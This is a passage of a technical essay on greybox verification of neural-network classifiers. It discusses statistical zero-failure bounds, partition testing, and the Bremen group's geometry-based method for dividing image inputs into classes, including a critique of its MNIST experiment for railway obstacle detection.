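# Greybox verification of neural networks: using internal structure to justify coverage in statistical testing

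## What a test of a trained network can show, and why coverage matters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A training procedure sets those constants from examples, so nobody writes down the rule by which the trained network tells a pedestrian from a signal post. Engineers who want to use such a network where mistakes are dangerous have to find out how often it errs, usually by running it on inputs whose correct answers they know and counting the mistakes. A statistical test infers from that count how often the network will fail in use.

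Greybox verification adds information from inside the network to such a test. Its proponents argue that an error count is convincing only if the tester can also show that the test inputs exercised the network's parts, or reached every class of input that the network handles differently. A test set's coverage is the share of these parts or classes that it reaches. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where researchers have argued since the 1980s over how much dividing inputs into classes adds to confidence in a program.

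### A network as a chain of mappings

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which holds a list of numbers. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, write the network as f(x) = φ_K(…φ₃(φ₂(x))). The function φ₂ computes the second layer from the input layer, φ₃ computes the third from the second, and so on up to the output. Each function is an inter-layer mapping, and each position in a layer is a neuron. To compute a neuron's value, the network multiplies every value in the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

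A toy network from the same survey shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and three neurons in its first hidden layer. The weights from the first input are (4, 0, −1), those from the second are (1, −2, 1), and all biases are zero. For the input (0, 1), the three sums are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The weights from these three neurons to the next layer are (2, 3, −1), (−7, 6, 4) and (1, −5, 9), respectively. The middle neuron outputs zero, so its weights contribute nothing. The new sums are 3, −2 and 8, which ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 8.

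If training had left a disastrous value in the middle triple, this input could not have exposed it. That is the basic intuition behind coverage. But the middle neuron in this toy network receives −2 times the second input and nothing from the first, so its sum never rises above zero and no permitted input can switch it on. A tester who tried to activate every neuron would therefore never succeed, even though the idle weights can do no harm.

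Image classifiers use a few more kinds of mapping. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) studies obstacle detectors for driverless freight trains. These detectors use convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A convolution slides the same small grid of weights across the image and computes one weighted sum at each position. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch. After several such steps, the network flattens the remaining grid into a list and passes it through dense mappings, which connect every value to every neuron of the next layer.

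The last step is softmax, which replaces each output value vᵢ with e^vᵢ divided by the sum of all the e^vⱼ. The results are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do. For example, the values 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the obstacle detector, the final number stands for "no obstacle", and the network gives that answer whenever this number is the largest. The formula does not guarantee that an answer with the value 0.67 is correct two times out of three, so somebody has to test the network to learn how often it is right.

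Testers have different degrees of access to a network's internals. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. Greybox testing also uses some internal information, such as which neurons were active, while white-box testing derives its tests from the full internals. Authors draw these lines differently. Peleska and colleagues call their method "grey-box" in their abstract and "white box", in quotation marks, in their conclusions. Greybox fits better because the method computes classes of images from the network's exact mappings but still estimates the error rate from randomly selected images. Huang and colleagues use the phrase "black-box nature" differently, to mean that people cannot readily explain what a network does, even when they can inspect every weight.

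### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the finished network misclassifies an input from the operational distribution with probability p. The probability that it classifies n independent inputs from that distribution correctly is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.01, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.049. A tester who observes such a run can therefore reject p = 0.01, and every larger value, at 95% confidence.

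A clean run of n tests excludes, at 95% confidence, every error probability p for which (1 − p)^n is below 0.05, which means n > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the required number of tests is roughly 3/p. Three thousand clean tests put the upper confidence limit at one error in a thousand, and three million put it at one in a million. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) gives a figure of about 4.6 million failure-free tests for 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million. The confidence level describes the testing procedure. If the true error probability exceeded the 95% limit, fewer than one in twenty runs of n tests would be clean.

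This derivation doesn't refer to layers, weights or neurons, so it holds equally for a lookup table or a human inspector. It also covers kinds of input that nobody thought of. If one such kind makes up a share q of all inputs in use, and the network gets every one of them wrong, then p is at least q. Three thousand tests without an error therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, any such kind with a share above one in a thousand.

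Image classifiers seldom complete that many tests without an error. Peleska and colleagues judged in December 2023 that no available training method could guarantee an error probability below one in a hundred. For a network that does err, they use another entirely black-box calculation, which takes the observed fraction of errors and adds a margin inversely proportional to the square root of n. At an error rate of about 4%, a margin of 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, this requires 367,702 images.

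The bound rests on four assumptions: independent inputs, the right distribution, correct labels and a fixed network. Independence fails easily with cameras, because 3,000 consecutive frames from a single journey may carry little more information than a few dozen separate photographs. Peleska and colleagues regard justifying independence as the crucial problem of black-box tests for a different reason. A network may group images in ways that no human would, so a selection that looks varied to people may have little variety in the network's grouping. This overstates the statistical problem, because independence depends on how the images are drawn, and images taken at random from real operation are independent however the network groups them. The concern does apply to collections that somebody assembled by picking types of obstacle and adding artificial variants of the pictures. Peleska and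 colleagues expect heavy use of such augmentation for railway obstacles.

The assumption about the distribution causes more trouble. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, point out that developers of ordinary software often have no data on how a new product will be used, that usage changes over time, and that different customers use the same product differently. Suppose a network errs on one rainy image in ten and never otherwise, and rain appears in 1% of the test images but in 20% of the images in service. The network's error probability is then 0.001 under test and 0.02 in service. A test with 500 images finds no errors with probability 0.61, and the tester then reports an upper limit of 0.006, less than a third of the error probability in service.

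Labels must be correct because the test compares the network's answers only with them. Hamlet and Taylor considered an automatic way to judge the results indispensable for large random tests of software, but for photographs, people usually have to supply the correct labels. Following ANSI/UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, Peleska and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. Comparing answers with labels cannot detect such an error, for instance when the network recognises a hat only from the face beneath it.

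Finally, the network must stay the same, because retraining changes the weights and the evidence about the old version does not carry over. Selecting among versions also weakens the evidence. If twenty candidate networks each have an error probability exactly at the 95% limit, each has a 5% chance of passing a test on fresh images without an error. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a developer reports only that one, its result does not support the bound at 95% confidence.

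### The argument for looking inside

Peleska and colleagues observe that earlier attempts to determine the residual error probability of trained networks relied mostly on statistics and ignored the structure of the network. They argue that training may have failed to create an appropriate classification cluster for some kind of image. A cluster is the set of inputs to which the network gives the same classification. They propose identifying the clusters from the layers of the trained network, refining them into smaller equivalence classes, and testing until the images have reached every class. They expect the classes to speed up the statistical analysis and to justify the claim that the test has not overlooked a kind of image that the network gets wrong. Their abstract calls the approach "essential for justifying" that the tests covered the network's neurons and inter-layer mappings.

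Their figures do not support the first claimed benefit. The black-box test needs about 370,000 images and the structure-aware test 450,000, though the second number comes from a worked example with invented classes and probabilities. They acknowledge that the structure-aware test needs more images but argue that its result is easier to justify.

Plain sampling may need impractically many inputs when failures are rare, as Mangal, Nori and Orso point out in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*. They hypothesize that analyzing the network's interior could remove redundant samples, but they do not test this experimentally.

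*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) applies a related idea to classifiers that compute a score and answer yes or no according to its sign. The method uses the scores themselves, not just whether each answer was right, and assumes that they follow a normal distribution within each class. In a simulation, the estimated upper bound on the error rate fell from 0.12 with 150 test points to 0.08 with 300, while the observed error rates were 0.06 and 0.05. In breast cancer data, the scores of the malignant cases passed a test for normality, but those of the benign cases failed it. A tester who uses such internal values replaces some of the sampling with an assumption about the network that can be false.

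The second benefit is a justification that the test missed no kind of input. If the four assumptions hold, the bound on p is valid whether or not the tester knows which neurons were active, so coverage adds nothing to it. Coverage can matter when the assumptions are in doubt. In the rain example, a tester who had sorted the 500 images by weather would have found about five rainy ones and known that the clean run was almost no evidence about rain. With an error rate for each class, the tester could also recompute the overall rate for a wetter railway line. But sorting by weather requires no knowledge of the network. The case for greybox verification therefore depends on whether classes or parts found inside the network correspond to differences in error that categories chosen without looking inside it would miss.

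### Paths through a program and through a network

The idea that a test should reach every part comes from programs with branches. A payroll program may have a separate formula for employees who leave mid-month. If no test case involves such an employee, a thousand correct payslips provide no evidence about that formula. The tester can find this gap by checking which statements the tests executed. Path coverage extends the idea to whole routes through the code. All inputs that follow the same route form one class, and the tester tries at least one input from each class.

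Networks with ReLU neurons have something similar to program paths. Each neuron is either on and passes its sum along, or off and contributes nothing. In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, all inputs that turn the same neurons on go through the same linear formula, much as all inputs on one path of a program go through the same statements. Huang and colleagues give the intuition that higher coverage suggests more of the network's behaviour has been tested, which leaves less room for undetected faults.

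The analogy with code coverage is limited. The code that runs a network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, and processing a single photograph may execute nearly all of it. A good network differs from a useless one in the values of its weights, which conventional code coverage does not measure. Counting combinations of active and inactive neurons instead is impractical because there are too many. The toy network above has six hidden neurons and at most 64 combinations, but a thousand neurons allow up to 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Even if most of these combinations never occur, a test set can cover only a tiny fraction of the total. Practical measures therefore have to be much coarser, such as the share of neurons that were active at least once.

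Branches in a program also have a meaning that regions of a network lack. A programmer wrote the mid-month formula for a case in the specification, so a mistake in it will tend to affect only the employees in that case. In a trained network, one neuron helps classify many kinds of image, and a wrong answer can arise from the joint effect of thousands of weights that all contributed to correct answers elsewhere. A test set that activates every neuron therefore doesn't show that their combinations are right.

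Repairing a network also differs from repairing a program. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) model debugging as the removal of a failure region, a set of failing inputs that a change to the program eliminates. Such models usually assume that the change introduces no new failures, which Frankl and colleagues note is not necessarily true of software. The assumption is poor for a network, because retraining shifts weights that correct answers on other inputs depend on.

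### What a division into classes adds to a random test

Long before anyone applied these ideas to neural networks, software researchers compared two ways of choosing a fixed number of test inputs. In random testing, the tester draws all n inputs from the whole domain. In partition testing, the tester divides the domain into classes and draws nᵢ inputs from class i. Let θ be the overall failure rate and θᵢ the failure rate within class i. Random testing finds at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n, and partition testing does so with probability 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ, where the product runs over all classes.

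With an overall failure rate of 0.005, 100 random tests have a 0.39 probability of finding a failure. A tester could instead divide the inputs into a large class with 99% of the probability and a small one with 1%, and run 50 tests in each. If all failures lie in the small class, its failure rate is 0.5, and 50 tests are almost certain to find one. If all failures lie in the large class, its failure rate is 0.00505, the 50 tests in the small class find nothing, and the probability of finding a failure drops to 0.22.

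| Allocation of 100 tests | All failures in the small class | All failures in the large class |
|---|---|---|
| Random over all inputs | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 50 in each class | almost 1 | 0.22 |
| 1 in the small class, 99 in the large | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The even split is better if the small class has a higher failure rate than the large one, and worse if it has a lower rate. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out the conditions behind such results. Chen and colleagues summarise the analysis as showing that partition testing is effective when the partition groups failing inputs together, but that a poor partition can make it many times less effective than random testing. Weyuker and Jeng also found that partition testing never does worse than random testing when all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests.

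Chen and Yu (1994) extended the guarantee to classes of any size, provided that the number of tests in each is proportional to its size. The last row of the table is an example. Because the logarithm is concave, the weighted average of the values ln(1 − θᵢ) cannot exceed ln(1 − θ), so the probability of missing every failure cannot exceed that of random testing. The guarantee does not help someone worried about rare and catastrophic inputs, because under proportional allocation a class that makes up one input in ten thousand receives only one test in ten thousand.

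Hamlet and Taylor estimated the typical advantage of partition testing over random testing by repeating and varying an earlier simulation by Duran and Ntafos, with 25 classes of inputs and one test in each. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of its inputs and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. The average probability of finding a failure was 0.75 with partition testing and 0.66 with random testing. Across their variations of this model, random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing, and in the original case 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests spread over the classes. Random testing is therefore more efficient if using the classes adds more than about 28% to the effort per test. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* analyzes the same trade-off formally, examining how much analysis effort makes even an ideal systematic method less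 efficient than random testing.

Hamlet and Taylor distrusted the simulation because its average failure rate, 0.04, was far too high for released software. This objection is less persuasive for image classifiers, because Peleska and colleagues consider the same error probability acceptable for a single obstacle detector whose results a larger system combines with others. The simulation may therefore describe networks better than the programs it was meant for.

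In the same study, Hamlet and Taylor found that partition testing benefits little from homogeneous classes, in which either all inputs succeed or all fail. Many testers aim for such classes because testing one input from each is then enough. Yet making the failing classes much less uniform reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%. Partition testing showed a clear advantage only when testers sampled more heavily where failures were likely, and Hamlet and Taylor concluded that this casts doubt on most methods that aim at coverage. This is a difficulty for greybox verification, because a method that finds many uniform classes inside a network gains little from them unless some of those classes fail much more often than the rest.

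In theory, one can divide inputs into perfectly homogeneous classes by grouping them according to both the program's answer and the correct answer. For a classifier, this gives the table of true and false positives and negatives. One test from every non-empty cell would prove or refute correctness, but nobody can pick an input from an error cell without having already found an error. Hamlet and Taylor call this partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". Peleska and colleagues define the clusters for their statistical test the same way, by the network's answer and the label, and then refine the error clusters into equivalence classes.

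A partition that helps to find failures can also weaken the conclusion from a test that finds none. If 100 random tests find no failures, the 95% limit on p is about 3%. If those tests are instead split evenly between the large and the small class, the limit rises to nearly 6%, because only 50 of them examine the class that supplies 99% of the inputs. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a specification divided into 100 classes, where one successful test in each gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs. Frankl and colleagues likewise distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults, from operational testing, which imitates real use. In their view, only operational testing offers a defensible estimate of the finished product's reliability.

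The formula for partition testing applies when the tester chooses how many inputs to take from each class. This is easy for a class such as "photographs taken in rain", but when classes are computed from a network's layers, the tester may not know which class an image belongs to until the network has processed it. Peleska and colleagues therefore select images at random and enlarge their batches until every batch contains at least one image from every known class. Such a batch finds errors about as well as any random test of the same size, and the classes record where the images fell. That record is worth the effort only if the class boundaries lie where the error rate changes, which the statistics do not guarantee.

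## Partitioning the input space of an image classifier from its layers

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) describes a geometry in which two inputs are close if a network computes similar outputs for them. Benfenati and Marta intended it for uses such as finding all the inputs for which a network predicts the same physical quantity, not for testing. Peleska and colleagues at the University of Bremen adapted the geometry to divide a classifier's possible input images into classes that a test can try to reach. Their adaptation groups inputs differently, and the resulting classes may or may not be related to the classifier's mistakes.

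### Distance measured at the output

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as 28 × 28 grey values, so an image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The Euclidean distance between two points carries little information about which digits they show, since a five shifted by a few pixels can be farther from the original five than some zeros are. Benfenati and Marta propose measuring distance at the network's output, where the digits are already separated, and using it to define a distance between inputs.

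They treat each layer as a manifold, a smooth space with any number of dimensions, such as a two-dimensional curved surface. Smooth inter-layer mappings Λ₁, …, Λₙ lead from the input manifold M₀ to the output manifold Mₙ. A Riemannian metric on Mₙ assigns a length to every small step in the output. The pullback of this metric assigns to each small step in the input the length of the output change it causes. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, and let g be the matrix of the output metric. The pullback is then JᵀgJ, and a small input step v has squared length vᵀJᵀgJv.

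For example, a network with inputs x and y and output s(2x + y), where s is a smooth, strictly increasing function, has the Jacobian s′ · (2, 1). A small step in the direction (1, 0) has a length proportional to 2, but a step in the direction (1, −2) has length zero because it leaves 2x + y unchanged. A metric that gives some nonzero steps length zero is called singular or degenerate.

The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps. With a single output, this is the total amount the output rises and falls along the path. A path of length zero is called a null curve, and the output stays constant along it. Benfenati and Marta put two inputs into the same equivalence class if the distance between them, measured along paths in this way, is zero. They show that the network computes the same output for every member of a class. In the example, the classes are the parallel lines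 on which 2x + y is constant.

Most networks have curved classes. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), a companion paper, gives an example with three inputs in which each class is a curved line. At each point, the eigenvectors of the pulled-back metric with eigenvalue zero are the directions that leave the output unchanged, and all other eigenvectors lead into a different class. The paper describes how a program can trace the curve by starting from one input and following that zero-eigenvalue direction step by step, which amounts to solving a differential equation.

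For a digit classifier with ten output probabilities, these classes have many dimensions. The probabilities add up to one, so at most nine can vary independently, and at every image there are at least 775 independent directions in which a small step leaves the output unchanged. Yet the classes are far too narrow for testing. If the network gives one image of a five a probability of 0.97 and another 0.96, the two belong to different classes, although it classifies both as fives. There are infinitely many such classes, so a finite test set can reach only a negligible fraction of them, and two photographs from real operation will almost never share one.

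### From equal outputs to equal decisions

A tester needs classes that depend on the network's decision, not on the exact probabilities. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (June 2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska first tried to define such classes by requiring the last mapping to give the value 1 for every image that the network classifies as an obstacle and a smaller value for every other image. All images classified as obstacles would then have the same output.

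The later report by Peleska and colleagues, published that December, has an explicit formula for this. Let p₁, …, p_k be the probabilities at the end of the network. For each type j, define

Ωⱼ(p) = Σᵢ ReLU(pᵢ − pⱼ).

Each term is positive if type i has a higher probability than type j and zero otherwise. The sum is therefore zero exactly when no other type has a higher probability than j. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, Ω₁ is 0, Ω₂ is 0.43 and Ω₃ is 0.58 + 0.15 = 0.73. If the classifier is less certain about an image and gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, Ω₁ is still 0. If two types tie for the highest probability, both their functions are zero, so neighbouring regions share their border.

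Appending Ωⱼ to the network gives a function Λʲ from images to single numbers, and Λʲ is zero exactly on the region where the network answers j. Inside this region the gradient of Λʲ is zero, so every direction is a null direction and any path that stays inside is a null curve. The infinitely many thin classes with answer j therefore merge into one region with as many dimensions as the image space.

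This only works if ReLU keeps its kink. Benfenati and Marta need smooth mappings, and Gleirscher and colleagues accordingly replaced ReLU by a smooth approximation. One such approximation is softplus, ln(1 + e^(kx))/k, which gets closer to ReLU as k grows. But softplus is never exactly zero and never exactly flat. A toy network with one input between −2 and 2 shows the effect:

Λ(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

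Because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, the output rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is 0 everywhere else. If softplus with k = 10 replaces each ReLU, the output is about 0.0007 at x = 1.5 and about 0.000005 at x = 2. Benfenati and Marta require all inputs in a class to have the same output, so these two inputs belong to different classes. The smoothed output falls steadily as x increases from 0 to 2, so every input in that range forms a class of its own. A larger k shrinks the differences without removing them. The method of Peleska and colleagues therefore needs the return to the original mappings, which they present as a simplification.

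Ordinary calculus can also replace the manifolds and metrics. By the chain rule, the network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, each evaluated at the values that the input produces in that layer. A direction v is null if the network's Jacobian times v is zero. This requires no pullback, and a program can compute each layer's Jacobian from the trained weights.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so Peleska and colleagues set it to 0 there and apply the chain rule as usual. They prove that the output still stays constant along any piecewise smooth curve whose direction is null at every point under this convention. In the toy network, the convention gives a slope of zero at x = 0, where the output peaks. This does not contradict the result, because the slope is 1 just to the left of the peak and −1 just to the right, so no path across it is null. The same proof covers max pooling,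 since the larger of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a).

Grey values run only from 0 to 1, so a black pixel can get brighter but not darker, and an ordinary derivative does not exist there. Peleska and colleagues use one-sided derivatives for such pixels. This matters for MNIST because nearly every image has a black background and therefore lies on the edge of the input space.

*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), a later paper in the Milan series, drops the smoothness requirement too, extending the theory to piecewise differentiable layers. It also introduces random walks on classes with more than one dimension. These classes have no single curve to trace, so a program has to choose among many null directions at each step.

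### Splitting a cluster into connected classes

In the toy network, let an output of zero mean "no obstacle". The output is zero for every x ≤ −1 and every x ≥ 1, and together these inputs form one classification cluster. The inputs −1.5 and 1.5 both belong to it and have the same output. But every path between them crosses the middle, where the output rises to 1 and falls back to zero. The shortest such path has length 2, so no null curve joins the two inputs. Peleska and colleagues therefore count two equivalence classes in this cluster, one on each side.

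The same distinction applies to images. Two images in a cluster belong to the same equivalence class if they can be joined by a path along which the network's answer stays the same. Gleirscher and colleagues stated that the obstacle region of an image classifier consists of several equivalence classes, so every path between certain pairs of obstacle images passes through images that the network classifies as "no obstacle". They did not measure how many equivalence classes the region contains.

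A program cannot try every curve between two images, so the Bremen method uses only chains of straight segments. Each point on a segment is a blend of the two images at its ends. A quarter of the way along, each pixel's value is three quarters of its value in the first image plus one quarter of its value in the second. A segment is null if the network gives the same answer for every blend.

The method builds the classes in two phases. In the first, the program goes through the training and validation images one by one. If a null segment leads from the new image to an image that already has a class, the new image joins that class. Otherwise, it becomes the representative of a new class. In the second phase, the program does the same with each fresh test image, so it can still add classes during testing. Testers can therefore begin their statistical evaluation right after training, without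 first finding all the classes, and use the number of new classes as part of the evidence.

This procedure can split a connected class. Suppose the network gives the same answer throughout an L-shaped region, and the first two images lie near the ends of opposite arms. The straight line between them leaves the L, so the second image starts a new class. A third image in the corner has a straight connection to both, but the program does not go back to merge classes. Peleska and colleagues accept this to keep the procedure simple. They report that superfluous classes were rare in their experiments, and argue that finer classes increase the number of tests without affecting the estimated error probability.

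A chain of null segments proves that two images belong to the same class, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they don't, because a path with more bends may exist that no image in the collection reveals. Proving that two pieces are separate would require showing that images with a different answer block every path between them, which is easy in one dimension but very hard in 784.

The partition depends only on how the network classifies images, even though its derivation uses the network's layers. Two networks with entirely different layers that classify every image alike have the same clusters and the same equivalence classes. Knowing the weights makes the check more reliable. Along a straight segment, each ReLU neuron switches on or off at a limited number of points, so a program that knows the weights can calculate exactly where the winning type changes. Without the weights,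 one could only try many blends and might miss a narrow gap.

Reaching every class therefore does not show that the test exercised every neuron and every inter-layer mapping, although Peleska and colleagues promise this in their abstract. Suppose we add a neuron computing ReLU(x − 1.9) to the toy network and subtract its value inside the outer ReLU. The new neuron is active only for x above 1.9, where the sum inside the outer ReLU is already negative, so the output and the classes stay the same for every permitted input. A test with the inputs −1.5 and 1.5 reaches both "no obstacle" classes but never activates the new neuron. One can reasonably defend classes based on answers by replying that a neuron that never affects an answer does not need a test, but then one can no longer claim that the test exercises every neuron.

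### The experiment with handwritten digits

Peleska and colleagues evaluated the method on MNIST because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for three types of obstacle, and they merged the digits 3 to 9 into one class, "no obstacle". They used 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation and testing.

The network is small, with about 26,000 trainable parameters. A convolution with a single 3 × 3 filter and ReLU produces a 28 × 28 grid of values, which 2 × 2 max pooling reduces to 14 × 14. The network flattens this grid into 196 values and passes them to a dense layer of 128 ReLU neurons, followed by a dense layer with four outputs and softmax. After 50 passes through the training data, the network classified 98.99% of the validation images correctly. Peleska and colleagues then rebuilt it in Mathematica from the trained weights and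 computed the gradients of the four functions Λʲ with the chain rule.

The first phase ran on all 60,000 training images, with one processor core for each of the four types. It produced five equivalence classes.

| Correct type | Training images | Equivalence classes | Misclassified images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 5,923 | 1 | none | 371 s |
| Digit 1 | 6,742 | 2 | 1 false negative | 1,998 s |
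| Digit 2 | 5,958 | 1 | 5 false negatives, 1 wrong obstacle type | 1,752 s |
| No obstacle | 41,377 | 1 | 5 false positives | 12,203 s |

Apart from the misclassified images, three of the four groups each form a single connected piece. For these groups, the partition is no finer than the list of answers the network can give, which a tester knows without computing gradients. Only the images of the digit 1 fell into two classes, and since the procedure can split a connected region, this split may only reflect the order in which the images were processed. These results fit poorly with the expectation of Gleirscher and colleagues that obstacle regions consist of several pieces. This may be because a path in 784 dimensions has many ways around any region with a different answer, and one is enough to join two images. However, the network and the images are too simple to settle how a real obstacle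 detector would behave.

The total running time was about four and a half hours of processor time, or just under three and a half hours with the four groups in parallel. Peleska and colleagues conclude that the approach scales well. The three slower groups each took about 0.3 seconds per image, even though one of them was around six times as large as the other two, and a single check in the second phase reportedly takes a few hundred milliseconds. Most images therefore probably joined a class after very few comparisons, as one would expect if nearly all of them belong to one big class. Peleska and colleagues attribute the faster time for the digit 0 to a suitable partner that the program found near the beginning of its list. With thousands of classes, the program would have to compare each new image with many others before it stopped searching, and the running time could rise steeply.

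The second phase took 21 seconds and ended after 327 test images. By then, the program had encountered two images that the network had assigned to the wrong obstacle type and one obstacle that it had classified as "no obstacle" with high probability. The complete test set of 10,000 images contained 52 such false negatives (0.52%). At this rate, a tester who only compares answers with labels will find the first false negative after about 190 images on average, so using the classes did not help find one noticeably sooner. About three in ten of the images show an obstacle digit, so the network missed roughly 1.7% of the obstacles.

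The network erred far less often on the training images, producing six false negatives in 60,000, or 0.01% (the published figure of 0.1% is an arithmetic error). The first phase therefore builds its classes from images on which the network makes hardly any mistakes, so any kinds of error that exist have to be found in the second phase, using new images with correct labels.

Peleska and colleagues discuss two threats to the validity of the evaluation. The first is that softmax suits only images with one object or none, while a real photograph may show a motorcycle in front of a truck at a level crossing. For such scenes they suggest sigmoid outputs, which give each object type an independent value between 0 and 1. The network reports type j if its value yⱼ is at least 0.5, which is exactly when ReLU(0.5 − yⱼ) is zero. This function also consists of a ReLU and a weighted sum, so the rest of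 the construction still applies. With sigmoid outputs, however, all values can be below 0.5, in which case the network reports neither an obstacle nor a clear track.

The other threat is the size of the input. A colour picture of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million values, some 8,000 times as many as an MNIST image, and a detector for such pictures needs far more than one filter. The larger input and the extra filters both increase the computation needed for each gradient. Peleska and colleagues expect the running time to remain acceptable for colour images. They describe the change from one value per pixel to three as the only real increase in mathematical complexity, but photographs also have many more pixels than MNIST digits.

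They also conclude that the trained network is suitable for the sensor system of an autonomous freight train. This can only mean that its error rate is below the 4% their system design tolerates for a single detector. The images showed digits, so the result is not evidence of how well the network would work on a train.

### Uniform answers and uniform correctness

By construction, the network gives the same answer for every member of an equivalence class. For a test of correctness, that answer would also have to be either right for all members or wrong for all of them. Peleska and colleagues assume this when they state that if the network misclassifies one member, it misclassifies every member.

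A connected class can still contain both inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. In the toy network, the class on the right contains every input from 1 to 2, and the network outputs "no obstacle" for all of them. Suppose the track is clear only from 1.5 upwards, and there is an obstacle for every input between 1 and 1.5. The network is then wrong on half of the class. If all inputs from −2 to 2 are equally likely in use and the network makes no other mistakes, its error probability is 1 in 8. A tester who tries −1.7 and 1.7 covers both "no obstacle" classes but finds no error. If the true boundary is at 1.01 instead, a randomly chosen input from the right-hand class will miss the error 99 times out of 100.

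Classifiers often make this kind of error because training has put the border between two answers in slightly the wrong place. The misclassified inputs then lie in a strip between the true border and the learned one. Throughout this strip the network gives the same answer as in the correct region next to it, so a short null segment connects the misclassified inputs to correctly classified ones, and they all fall in the same connected class.

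Peleska and colleagues guard against this by using the labels, which already keep false negatives in separate clusters. Two images belong to the same class only if a null segment joins them and the network is either right at every point on the segment or wrong at every point. In the toy network, this rule splits the right-hand class at 1.5, so that within each part the network is either always right or always wrong.

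The rule is hard to apply. The output and its gradient are both zero on either side of 1.5, so Λ does not show where the border is. To find it, the tester has to know the correct answers for points along the segment, but a collection of labelled images gives them only for the end points. The points in between are unlabelled blends, and some may have no correct answer. For example, the image halfway between a photograph of a car on the track and a photograph of a cow on the track is a double exposure with a faint car and a faint cow, and it is not clear what a detector should output for it.

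Comparing only the labels at the two ends of a segment can group unrelated errors together. Suppose the toy track has an obstacle between 1 and 1.2 and another between 1.8 and 2, with clear track between them. The inputs 1.1 and 1.9 are both false negatives and a null segment joins them, so a program that compares only the end points would put them into one class of errors. But the network correctly classifies most of the inputs on that segment. The two errors have different causes, and finding one would give no information about the other.

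The earlier version by Gleirscher and colleagues shows more plainly that the tester relies on labels to identify misclassified images. They formed classes only from images that the network classifies as obstacles. An obstacle that the network misses falls outside every class, and the tester recognises the failure because the image came from a collection of known obstacles. The later version gives such images their own classes, but the tester still needs the label to assign an image to one. In the digit experiment, too, the labels revealed the twelve misclassified training images. The count of five classes excludes these images. Under the rule for separate error classes, they would add at least four classes, one for each combination of correct and wrong answer, and at most twelve, if no two images share a class.

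An image in operation has no label. The method can still establish which connected region the image belongs to, but that region may contain both correct and incorrect answers. A class of false negatives therefore records errors that testers have already found, and it cannot be used to flag an unlabelled image nearby as a likely error.

Connectedness can still expose one kind of error. If the toy track had an obstacle at every input up to −1, the whole left-hand class would be wrong and the whole right-hand class right. A single test on the left would reveal the problem, but a tester who knew only the two possible answers might settle for examples from the right. Something similar could happen if a railway detector answered "no obstacle" both for clear tracks and for pictures taken through a fogged lens, provided that images with a different answer completely separated the two groups. This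 would be a case of the missing cluster that worries Peleska and colleagues. The method helps only to the extent that such errors occupy separate pieces, and the digit experiment found hardly any.

An experiment could measure how often they do. For each misclassified image in a fresh test set, a program would search for a chain of null segments linking it to a correctly classified image with the same answer. If it finds a chain for most of them, the connected classes contain both right and wrong answers, and reaching every class would be weak evidence of correctness. The published evaluation does not include this comparison, though the 52 false negatives in the MNIST test set would have been enough for a first attempt. A complementary check could use random walks like those in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*. Starting from a correctly classified image,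 a program could move randomly through inputs for which the network computes the same output, while people judge at intervals whether the original answer is still right.

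## Estimating the chance that a class of inputs was missed

The Bremen method divides a classifier's input images into connected classes and tests until the images have reached every class on the list. The list may be incomplete because the program finds classes only from images already collected. The Bremen group proposed two statistical tests to address this problem. In June 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues adapted the coupon collector's problem. In December 2023, Peleska and colleagues kept a small part of that approach in a more elaborate test. Both tests assume that images arrive independently, with a fixed probability for each class. The zero-failure bound makes the same assumption about the images but needs no classes, so all three methods are easy to compare.

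### Collecting coupons

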